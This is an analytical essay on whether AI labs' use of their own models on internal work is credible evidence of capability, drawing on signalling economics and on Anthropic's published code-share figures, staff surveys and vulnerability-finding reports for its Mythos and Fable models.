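# Does a Lab's Use of Its AI on Its Own Products Make Its Capability Claims Credible?

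## What does a lab claim when it says it uses its own AI?

Programmers call it dogfooding when a company does its real work with a product it is developing, often before customers can buy it. The companies that build large AI models ("labs" for short) do this a great deal. Their engineers write software with the models they are still improving, and the labs publish figures on how much of the code the model wrote, how much faster staff think they work, and how many faults the model caught.

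Labs often use such figures to support a capability claim, which is a statement that a model can do a given kind of task at a given level, such as finding security flaws as well as a professional does. Most readers cannot run the test themselves, so they have to decide how much the lab's own use should count. Software companies were inviting this kind of trust decades before anyone sold chatbots.

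### Dog food

The phrase "eating your own dog food" came out of Microsoft in the 1980s. GeekWire recounts the story from a podcast interview with Paul Maritz, a former senior executive there. Jim Harris, who ran Microsoft's sales to computer makers, liked to ask after a presentation whether the dogs would eat the dog food. He was probably thinking of the Alpo television advertisements in which the actor Lorne Greene said he fed the food to his own dogs. Maritz ran LAN Manager, a networking product that had no customers and competed with Novell, which was far ahead. In 1988 he wrote to his team that if they had no users, they would have to become the users. Brian Valentine, who led engineering, set up an internal server called "dogfood", and people kept using the name.

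The team used LAN Manager because nobody else would, and they wanted to make it better, so their use of it was not evidence that it was good. Much later, engineers inside Microsoft still explained the habit as a way to improve a product. In *Microspeak*, the Windows engineer Raymond (2011) defined dogfooding as using the product you are working on in production, meaning for live work that people depend on. The team that wrote the Exchange mail server, for example, moved itself onto a server running a recent build of Exchange. An unfinished Exchange might expose a bug in an unfinished Windows, leaving the Windows division without email while somebody investigates. But Raymond says the whole purpose is to find such problems before customers do.

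The second purpose is persuasion. A buyer may reasonably ask why anyone should rely on a program that its own makers won't, and a company that does rely on its program can answer that question in advance. A team looking for faults learns most when the product breaks but has little reason to tell outsiders, while a sales department wants to publicize the days when everything worked. So most of what the public hears about a company's use of its own product is meant to persuade, even where the real reason for using it is to find faults.

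AI companies lean on the second purpose openly. Sherwood News' *Big Tech's strategy for selling AI* collects examples: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says he is building an AI agent to help him be chief executive, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia says he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use $250,000 worth of AI tokens, the units in which providers bill for a model's work. Meta pushes its internal AI tools hard enough that their use shows up in performance reviews. The article's complaint is that companies press their staff to adopt AI and then point to the adoption as proof that it works. It also allows that they may be right, early and self-interested at the same time. I take that to be

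 the fair reading.

### A model that few people could test

The question became pressing on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American lab behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

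Because attackers could use the same skill, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. This arrangement, called Project Glasswing, had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. It also included more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic published. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the company's own technical account. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers, and the researchers conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of their write-ups. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can recover the text from it,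 but once the text is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document has not changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the write-up in April, but readers still can't tell from it how serious the flaw is or how many searches found nothing.

The computer scientist Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objected that it was hard to tell how much better Mythos was than its predecessor because the model was private. On one well-known security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and its predecessor 66.6%, which looked to him like steady progress. He also noted that Anthropic had accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, a week earlier, and that researchers promptly found serious flaws in it. He advised discounting the companies' claims almost entirely until somebody independent can check them. That seems too strict for the flaws Anthropic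 had named in OpenBSD, the video library FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, which already had patches that anyone could study, but he had a point about the thousands of flaws it had not named.

On 9 June, sooner than its April announcement had suggested, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly this followed the company's judgment, less than three months earlier, that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen each request and send any they flag as cybersecurity work to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public could therefore try Fable 5 on ordinary programming, but a customer who asked it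 to write an attack was testing the safeguards and learned almost nothing about the ability Anthropic had described in April.

Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including some of its own employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone, Sherwood News reported. Public access returned 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then OpenAI had also limited a new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers.

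Anthropic has since widened access, opening an expanded three-tier programme on 6 October through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, continued the split, with Fable 5.2 available to all users and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass vetting.

But a lab's staff work with each new model before outsiders do, so the gap reopens every time. Anthropic's engineers were already using the 5.2 models for software migrations before release, and in March the company had polled its researchers about their output with Mythos Preview, which it had not yet announced publicly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has had a partial view of Anthropic's internal evidence. It spent eleven weeks between August and October examining whether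 AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists what the team was given, including performance data on unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees, but not unrestricted access to the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the basis for METR's conclusions on trust.

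### What the labs publish

Four kinds of self-use evidence come up again and again, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains three of them:

- Code share is the fraction of a company's new code that the model wrote: more than 80% of what Anthropic merged into its codebase, as of May 2026.
- Staff surveys ask employees how much the model helps, and in the March poll of 130 people the median answer was about four times as much output as with no AI at all.
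- Searches of the lab's own code count the faults a model catches there; Anthropic found, looking back, that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site.
- Internal red-team reports describe what a lab's own staff found when they probed a model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, as Carlini and colleagues did with Mythos Preview.

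Much of the detail is in system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tested abilities, behaviour and risks, which sometimes run to hundreds of pages. For example, Anthropic described the method of its staff poll in the system card for a different model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Other labs publish similar evidence. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft estimated in April 2025 that software had written 20 to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, and that they merged 70% more code changes each week. These figures are old for this field. Pichai and Nadella gave theirs in spoken remarks and did not explain how they were calculated.

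### Useful, better, expert, superhuman

A lab that cites its own use of its AI might be claiming any of four things. The weakest claim is that the model is useful, meaning that people get more done with it than without it. A stronger claim is that it beats the alternatives, such as a rival's model or an older one. The third is that it matches experts, and the strongest is that it is superhuman, or better than the best people at the task. Each claim needs a different comparison to support it. Anthropic's April statement falls between the last two because it allows that a few people may still be better than the model.

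It is easy to confuse the claim that a model beats its predecessor with the claim that it beats humans or rival models. Carlini and colleagues report that the older Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and that Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This is strong evidence of an advance on the older model, but the comparison doesn't include humans or rival labs' models.

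A model can write half the changes a company merges even if every engineer there is a better programmer, so code share is especially easy to misread as a measure of the model's skill. Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to write a certain kind of change and nearly always gets it right. Prompting the model and reading its draft takes the engineer 12 minutes, and if the draft is bad, the engineer discards it and writes the change by hand. If *p* is the chance that a draft is good, the average time per change is 12 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes, which is less than 60 whenever *p* is above 0.2. A model that fails on nearly four tasks out of five is therefore worth using, provided the engineer spots the bad drafts. At *p* = 0.5, the model writes half the changes and the average time falls to 42 minutes.

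Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Claude's share of the code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But according to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025, and only about as good by the time of writing. They had good reason to rely on Claude more and more even while they considered its code inferior, because it was fast and cheap.

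The same document does call Claude superhuman at one task, based on a test. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Unlike the code share, this result comes with a human comparison on the same task. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and does not carry over to real training runs. It also reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals itself.

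## When does using your own product count as a credible signal?

A lab with an excellent model will tell the public that its own engineers rely on it, but a lab with a mediocre model will probably say the same if nobody can check. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Cheap talk is one kind of signal, which is their term for any observable act or statement from which others infer something they cannot see. Economists have studied which signals deserve belief for about fifty years, mostly in the context of job applicants, salesmen and hostile governments, and much of what they found also applies to labs.

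### A degree that teaches nothing

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. A poor worker produces 1 and a good worker produces 2. Either can buy education, which in this model doesn't increase what they produce. An amount *y* of education costs the poor worker *y*, counting time and effort as well as fees, but costs the good worker only *y*/2 because studying is easier for them.

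Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everybody else. A poor worker who studies nets 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the 1 available without studying whenever *y*\* is above 1. A good worker who studies nets 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 as long as *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the good workers to study. At 1.5, for example, studying would net a poor worker 0.5 and a good worker 1.25. The employer's belief that educated workers are better is then correct, even though nobody learned anything useful.

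Education works as a signal only because it costs less productive workers more. If it cost everyone the same, Spence points out, everyone would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart. Even with unequal costs, the requirement can be too low to separate the two kinds of worker. Suppose half the workers are less productive, and the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Both kinds of worker will then get the education, because either would be worse off without it, and the employer learns nothing from it.

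Applicants in Spence's model need not think of themselves as signalling. They study because it pays, much as Microsoft's LAN Manager team ran its own product because the product had no other users. Spence also notes that a signal can be informative for some jobs and useless for others, because its cost may depend on one ability and not another. Running a company's software on an AI model is expensive if the model programs badly, but not noticeably more so if it is bad at breaking into other people's systems, so the practice is poor evidence of hacking ability.

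Spence chose a market in which job applicants appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. There are only a few leading AI labs, and each releases a new model every few months, so they can build one, which should help outsiders. If people catch a lab exaggerating, they will trust its claims less at the next release.

### Running on the model, and saying so

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a lab's coding model is strong or weak. Any lab gains 10, in customers and investment, if outsiders believe its model is strong. The lab can actually let its model write and change the software that customers depend on, which gains it 5 in saved work if the model is strong but loses it 30 in rework and outages if the model is weak.

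A weak lab would end up 20 worse off, since it would gain 10 from being believed but lose 30 by using its model, so it keeps the model out of production. A strong lab ends up 15 better off and goes ahead. Anyone who sees a lab really using its model can therefore conclude that the model is strong. This makes real use a costly signal, meaning that a sender without the claimed quality would lose more by sending it than it would gain by being believed.

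Merely reporting such use doesn't distinguish the strong lab from the weak one, because both publish reports. The weak lab loses 2 by publishing a false report, in staff time to assemble flattering figures and some risk of embarrassment, but it still comes out 8 ahead if people believe the report.

Labs can keep reporting success even after readers realize that weak labs do it too. Suppose that 30% of labs are strong, that all labs report success, and that readers therefore give each one a 0.30 chance of being strong. If the value of being believed falls in proportion, a report now brings in 3. A lab that stays silent gets nothing, because readers assume it is weak. A weak lab gives up 2 to get 3, so it keeps reporting even though readers learn nothing from the reports, just as people keep getting a degree that everybody has.

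Outsiders nearly always see only a lab's report that it uses its own product. They can observe the use itself only when it leaves public traces, such as a publicly readable code repository, or when someone with access inspects it, as METR did at Anthropic.

### How much can talk convey?

Cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, can still convey information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on what the sender says about it. The paper proves that once each side has adjusted to the other, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the number lies in. It also shows that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the more the two parties' preferences agree.

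A simple example shows where the ranges come from. Suppose model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers want an accurate estimate, and the lab wants them to overrate its model by 0.1. The lab calls models above some cut-off *c* "good" and those below it "poor". Buyers who hear "poor" estimate *c*/2, the middle of the lower range, and buyers who hear "good" estimate (1 + *c*)/2. A lab whose model is at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two words, or some labs with models close to the cut-off would switch words. Its preferred estimate, *c* + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the buyers' two estimates, so *c* = 0.3 and "good" covers the top 70% of models. If the lab wants buyers to overrate its model by 0.25 or more, the cut-off drops to zero and the lab calls every model "good".

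Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that talk can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but conveys no information when one side's gain is the other's loss. So the same sentence can be informative inside a company and nearly empty outside it. A Windows engineer who told the Exchange team that the new build was working well had every reason to be accurate, since both wanted the bugs found. When the sales department repeats the claim to customers, the two sides mostly lack that shared interest.

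In practice, though, exaggeration usually has some consequences for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who is hurt more by bigger lies. Nearly everyone still inflates their claims. Receivers expect this and discount what they hear, so they are not fooled on average, but a sender who told the truth would be discounted too and end up underrated. Low-quality senders still reveal themselves by making lower claims. Those near the top cluster at the highest claims available, so receivers can't tell the very good from the merely good. If the model fits labs at all well, superlatives are the least useful part of an announcement, and an honest lab can't fix this alone by being modest.

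Claims come closer to the truth as the deterrents to lying get stronger. Kartik mentions several deterrents, including random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying figures, and people's dislike of lying. In the example above, if an auditor examines one report in four and always recognises a false one, the weak lab stops reporting when the penalty exceeds 32, because a quarter of the penalty is then more than the 8 it stood to gain. Legal liability for what a company tells investors works similarly, and it is relevant to the code-share figures in securities filings.

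### How far should belief move?

Real evidence is rarely as clear-cut as the cases so far, in which a lab either can or cannot send a signal. A strong lab may have a bad quarter, and a weak one may sincerely believe that its model is working extremely well. It helps to ask how often each kind of lab would produce the evidence.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's model is strong. Among 100 such labs, 30 would have strong models and 70 would have weak ones. If 95% of the labs with strong models and 80% of those with weak models report success with their own model, we would expect 28.5 reports from the first group and 56 from the second. A report of success therefore raises the outsider's estimate only from 30% to about 34% (28.5 out of 84.5).

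If an auditor checks the reports and only 10% of weak labs get one published, strong labs still contribute 28.5 reports but weak labs contribute only 7. The chance that a published report comes from a strong lab rises to about 0.80, even though strong labs have done nothing differently.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, before the audit and 9.5 afterwards. The outsider starts with odds of 30 to 70 and updates by multiplying them by this ratio. Making strong labs more forthcoming barely helps. Without an audit, the outsider's belief would reach only 0.35 even if every strong lab reported success. The debate should therefore be about the 80%, which is how often a lab with a weak model would have published the same thing.

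Collecting more reports is a poor substitute for an audit. A lab willing to inflate one figure about a model will probably inflate the others, so five figures from one lab about the same model are not independent. If they were independent, and each had a ratio of 1.2, together they would bring belief to about 0.50.

A lab's silence should change readers' beliefs about its strength much more than an announced success does. Without an audit, only 1.5 strong labs and 14 weak ones report no success, so a lab that reports none has about a 0.10 chance of being strong. Readers of company announcements seldom make this inference.

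### Reading silence

Economists have a stronger version of that inference. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because buyers can check whatever the seller shows. Milgrom found that buyers should assume anything a salesman withholds is unfavorable to the product.

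Suppose four labs have scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a test that any customer could rerun. If none of them published, customers would assume each lab had the average score, 60, so the lab with 90 publishes. Customers then assume the other three score 50, their average, so the lab with 70 publishes too. That lowers the assumed score to 40, so the lab with 50 publishes, and the lab with 30 gains nothing by staying silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and it reveals every score even though no lab was required to publish.

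Each step depends on customers being able to check the number, and with most self-use evidence they can't. An outsider can't rerun a company's year of software development. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a hypothetical company selling shares to the public with an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by its own bankers, and an impressive demonstration of its technology. An investor can't rely on the demonstration the way they can on the audited accounts, because the company chose what to demonstrate.

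Customers must also know what there was to disclose. Everyone knows when a lab has a public benchmark score. But if a lab tries its model in ten departments and it does well in three, the lab can write about those three without outsiders noticing that the other seven are missing. This is selective disclosure, and it can be done even when every published figure is true. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a paper on how AI developers show that their work is socially beneficial, Rosenstock (2023) observes that companies stress the measures on which a product does well and omit related ones on which it does badly. People accept this so widely that they tend to call it business as usual rather than deception.

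A lab sometimes has a legitimate reason not to publish its evidence. Suppose that 30 of the 100 labs are strong and that the evidence can be checked, so weak labs have nothing to show. If every strong lab published, silence would prove weakness. But if half of the strong labs cannot publish, the silent group contains 15 strong labs and 70 weak ones, and a silent lab has about a 0.18 chance of being strong. Silence is then still evidence of weakness, but not proof, and weak labs can give the same excuse.

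Anthropic was in this position in April. It could not describe unpatched flaws, and a company with much less to show could have made the same claim. Publishing hashes of the write-ups was a sensible response, because readers can punish the company later if the write-ups lack substance or never appear. The redactions from METR's assessment in October are harder to interpret. Anthropic's reason, that competitors could use the material, is plausible, but it would cover almost any internal evidence. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a short policy paper on AI signalling, also lists conflicts between transparency, privacy and security among the drawbacks of credible signals.

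One remedy is to settle in advance what every lab must report. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that leading AI companies publish information about how far they have automated their own research, and that Congress legislate for transparency about how they manage the risks. If all the labs published the same measures on the same dates, readers would notice a missing number and could begin to draw conclusions from it.

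### Four ways of paying

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the work on government signals to AI. It describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or breaks its promise. One of its case studies covers companies that release language models.

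*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Quek (2020), classifies signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender then does. These two properties give four possible mechanisms. Earlier scholars had recognised two, sinking costs and tying hands, which differ in both properties. The other two had no name.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | An AI example from CSET | Nearest counterpart in own use |
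|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Announcing that a product depends on the model, so that failures embarrass the lab |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | Money already spent on computing and staff training |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Sustained verification of AI systems | Continuing bills for computing and for checking the model's work |
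| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investments in models whose workings people can interpret | Rebuilding engineering around the model, which pays off if the model works |

A lab's use of its own product involves some of each kind of cost, but I think the costs are mainly reducible. A lab that reorganises its teams around a model disrupts its work and invests in new tools at the start, and it recovers that investment only if the model does the job. The fit is imperfect because a government that has called up its troops can choose to get value back by carrying out its threat, while a lab cannot choose to have a good model. This difference makes own use a better signal of capability, since a weak lab that makes the same investment never recovers it.

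Sunk spending is less informative than it looks. An engineer can spend $250,000 on tokens for a bad model as easily as for a good one, so the kind of spending Jensen Huang of Nvidia would like to see does not by itself meet Spence's condition. It could still be informative if a strong lab gained more from the attention than a weak lab paying the same price, for instance because customers who try the strong lab's model stay.

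Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat had cost X, or would cost it, 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A high cost made the threat more credible under every mechanism, but a low cost did so only when X could recover it by following through. The experiment was about war, and it measured what people find convincing rather than what should convince them. Still, it suggests that the public may find a lab's claims more credible after even a modest investment in its own model, if the investment seems to make sense only for a lab that believes those claims.

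*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four mechanisms to whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties that also affect labs. The first is that the gain from being believed can grow larger than the loss that deters bluffing. In the example above, real use separates strong labs from weak ones because a weak lab would lose 30 by relying on its model and gain only 10. Shortly before a large contract or a stock-market listing, being believed might be worth 40, and then a weak lab would run production on its model, put up with the outages, and look exactly like a strong one.

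The other difficulty is that the sender can change after sending the signal. Patell and Guest have in mind governments whose personnel and aims shift, but models change faster. Evidence from a lab's engineers usually concerns a particular version of a model in a particular harness (the software that gives the model tools, context and a working procedure). Customers may get a later version, a different harness, or safeguards like those on Claude Fable 5.

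### Expensive, or hard to fake?

Rosenstock uses two popular examples from biology to introduce fakeability, or how difficult it is to send a signal successfully when the thing it stands for is absent. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which shows that it is fit and hard to catch. A slow gazelle cannot leap like that. But some harmless frogs have evolved the bright colours of poisonous frogs, which protect them even though they have no poison.

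A signal can be hard to fake without being expensive. A lab that has a working repair for a serious flaw that experts had missed for 27 years can publish it for almost nothing, while a lab that never found such a flaw has nothing to publish. An expensive signal can also be easy to fake, since any rich company can run up a huge bill for tokens. Rosenstock nevertheless treats cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of looking at the same thing, because they have the same effect on incentives. In a model of people who apologise after cheating a partner, Rosenstock and O'Connor had earlier found that an apology that is either costly or hard to fake can sustain cooperation, provided that the same parties meet often enough.

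The worked example is consistent with this, since the labs were separated by the weak lab's cost, which was 30 in one case and 2 in the other. Nobody can fake a signal when that cost is prohibitive. Still, I think it is better to ask whether own use can be faked than how much it costs, because the first question directs attention to the weak lab. People who ask about cost tend to look at how much the lab they are evaluating has spent.

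How easily a signal can be faked also changes over time. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Staff use of an AI tool may have been a fair sign of its usefulness before companies tracked it. Once a company counts that use in performance reviews, as Meta does, employees have a reason to use the tool even if it doesn't help them.

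Labs could also make their claims easier to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by dozens of people from labs, universities and research institutes, calls for verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be falsifiable, for which people can produce evidence and arguments. The paper mainly concerns safety, security, fairness and privacy, but several of its proposals would suit capability claims too. Outside auditors could examine a random sample of the changes a model made. Audit trails, records of what a system did and when, would let them trace each change to the person or model that wrote it. If labs shared their incidents, readers would see the outages as well as the successes.

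Brundage and colleagues also borrow a method from nuclear and aviation safety, where engineers set out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that links the two. In a typical AI announcement, the claim might be that a model programs as well as an expert, and the evidence that it wrote most of the company's new code. The linking argument is usually missing, and supplying it would require facts about who checked the code and how much they threw away. They warn that some important claims cannot be verified and that many are too vague even to test. "Our engineers love it" is too vague, whereas "An outside reviewer accepted 90 of 100 randomly chosen changes without edits" would be a good start.

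### When the lab profits anyway

Labs get their own models early and at cost, and the models save them work. One could object that labs give up nothing by using these models, so their use isn't evidence of the models' capabilities.

The objection fails logically, because a lab's use of its own model can be a credible signal even when the lab benefits from it directly. In the worked example, the strong lab gains 5 from real use, not counting any benefit from impressing outsiders. The signal still works because the weak lab would lose 30. Similarly, the gazelle's leap uses strength and agility that the animal needs anyway to escape. An outsider needs to know whether a lab with a worse model would have found the same behaviour worthwhile.

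Spence wrote that education in his model could be useful as well as informative, but that if it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily and it may stop working as a signal. Similarly, if the weak lab gained 1 instead of losing 30, both labs would run production on their models, and doing so would no longer distinguish them. Whether own use is informative therefore depends on how bad a model has to be before using it becomes unprofitable.

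A lab's use of its own model for ordinary programming seems to be quite a poor signal of the model's capability. The engineer in the earlier example, who checks every draft, saves time with any model that is right more than a fifth of the time. Labs with strong models and labs with weak ones will therefore both use them heavily, and both can truthfully say so. When engineers check the model's work, their use of it is decent evidence that the model is useful but very weak evidence that it matches an expert.

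A lab's use of its own model is even weaker evidence that the model beats a rival's. The lab pays less for its own model than a customer would and has good reason to keep unreleased code off a competitor's servers, so it would probably use its own model even if the rival's were somewhat better. If its engineers insisted on the rival's model anyway, that would be some evidence that the rival's is better.

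The answer changes when nobody checks the drafts. Suppose the engineer spends 5 minutes on the prompt and puts the result straight into a product, where each bad change takes ten hours to repair. If *p* is the chance that a change is good, the average time per change is now 5 + (1 − *p*) × 600 minutes. This is less than the 60 minutes needed to write the change by hand only if *p* is above about 0.91, so labs with middling models would lose time by working this way. But if a bad change takes only an hour to repair, as it might in an internal dashboard, any *p* above about 0.08 is enough, and the use is again uninformative. An outsider would therefore do well to ask what the lab lets the model change without review, and how much harm the model's mistakes do to the lab.

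## What does the share of code written by the lab's AI show?

The share of code written by the model gets more headlines than any other figure labs publish about their own use of AI. TechSpot calls it "the new tech firm flex". But companies count different things under the same name, and even a careful count doesn't show how much more the engineers got done.

### From 50% to 90%, depending on the count

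In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim, based on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff. The post put AI's share of merged lines (code added to the shared codebase) at more like 50%. The share came closer to 90% only if one also counted useful scraps, such as single-use scripts.

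The post urged Anthropic to publish the number in an official document and explain what it covered. *When AI builds itself* did roughly that in June 2026. It reported that Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged to production in May. A footnote explains that company leaders' estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other programs generate automatically. The Decoder still used the higher number in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, although the article gives both.

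In October Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't disclose how much of the code reaches production without human correction. Without a definition, the rise since May could mean that Claude took on more of the work, that Anthropic went back to a broader count, or both.

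Figures from other companies are no easier to compare:

| Company | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production that its records attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | Over 90% | September 2026 | "Contributions", which the filing does not define |
| Google | 75%, up from 50% in late 2025 | 2026 | New code that AI generates; in 2024 the company added that engineers review it |
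| Microsoft | 20 to 30% | April 2025 | Code in its repositories, as its chief executive estimated in conversation |
| OpenAI | 70% more merged changes a week | October 2025 | Changes by engineers, whatever share of them the model wrote |

Microsoft's figure, taken literally, covers old code as well as new. Suppose a company has 100 million lines of code written by people and adds 10 million in a year, 7.5 million of them written by AI. It could accurately report either that AI writes 75% of its new code or that AI has written about 7% of the code in its repositories.

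### Eight times the code, or forty-five

Anthropic also publishes figures on the volume of code per engineer. In June it reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the registration statement, which Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes in Spanish, the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If both figures used the same measure, output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

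Some of that growth may be real, since Anthropic's engineers had newer models by then. But "contributed" may cover more than "merged", and an average can be far from the typical case. If nine out of ten engineers produce eight times as much code as in 2024, and the tenth runs many AI agents day and night and produces 378 times as much, the average is 45 times the old level, while the typical engineer is at eight. The June document uses both "typical" and "on average" for its eightfold figure, so it is unclear which Anthropic calculated.

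The Brazilian site TecStudio presented the larger multiple as a productivity gain in the title of its article *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* ("45 times greater productivity", 2026). Anthropic had warned in June that even the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Its own research staff estimated their gain at about half the eightfold figure.

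Claude's share of the code could reach 80 or 90% without Claude taking over any of the work that people used to do, if the total volume of code grew enough. Suppose engineers kept writing as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote everything beyond that. If the total were eight times the 2024 volume, Claude's share would be seven-eighths, or 87.5%. At 45 times the 2024 volume, it would be about 98%.

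That isn't what happened at Anthropic, where engineers increasingly direct and review, and one employee reported writing no code for about five months. If each engineer's output was 45 times its 2024 volume and Claude wrote 90% of it, the remaining tenth would be 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024. It is hard to believe that people who have mostly stopped typing code wrote that much by hand. Anthropic hasn't published enough to explain the discrepancy. The remainder may be largely automatically generated files and lines by Claude that the records missed. Claude's true share may also be well above 90%, or the two figures may count different things.

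### What a line of code leaves out

The share counts a line as the AI's if the AI produced its text. If an engineer spends a morning working out why a service keeps failing and then asks the model for a ten-line repair, the model wrote 100% of the code that day. The count leaves out the engineer's diagnosis and any drafts the engineer threw away. Amodei doesn't treat the share as a measure of how much human work the AI has replaced. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him saying that with Claude at 90%, "you need just as many software engineers", who edit, write the hardest tenth themselves, or supervise a group of models.

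Lines of code also differ enormously in value. Redwood Research argued that AI lets people produce low-value code with very little effort, which raises the model's share of code but adds only a little to output. It guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. One reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for what they merge, so such a small gain would mean that the quality of merged code had collapsed. The reader expected productivity to rise at least fourfold.

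However, the post could be right even if code quality doesn't fall. Engineers tend to do the most valuable work first. When code becomes easier to produce, they move on to jobs that weren't worth the effort before, so the extra code can matter less than the old code even if it has no faults.

The code a lab's AI writes sometimes matters a good deal. According to Anthropic, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. That estimate measures how long the work would have taken rather than its value, and before Claude nobody at Anthropic had thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. The fall in errors is better evidence than the estimate or the number of fixes, because customers could notice it.

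### When the staff don't pay

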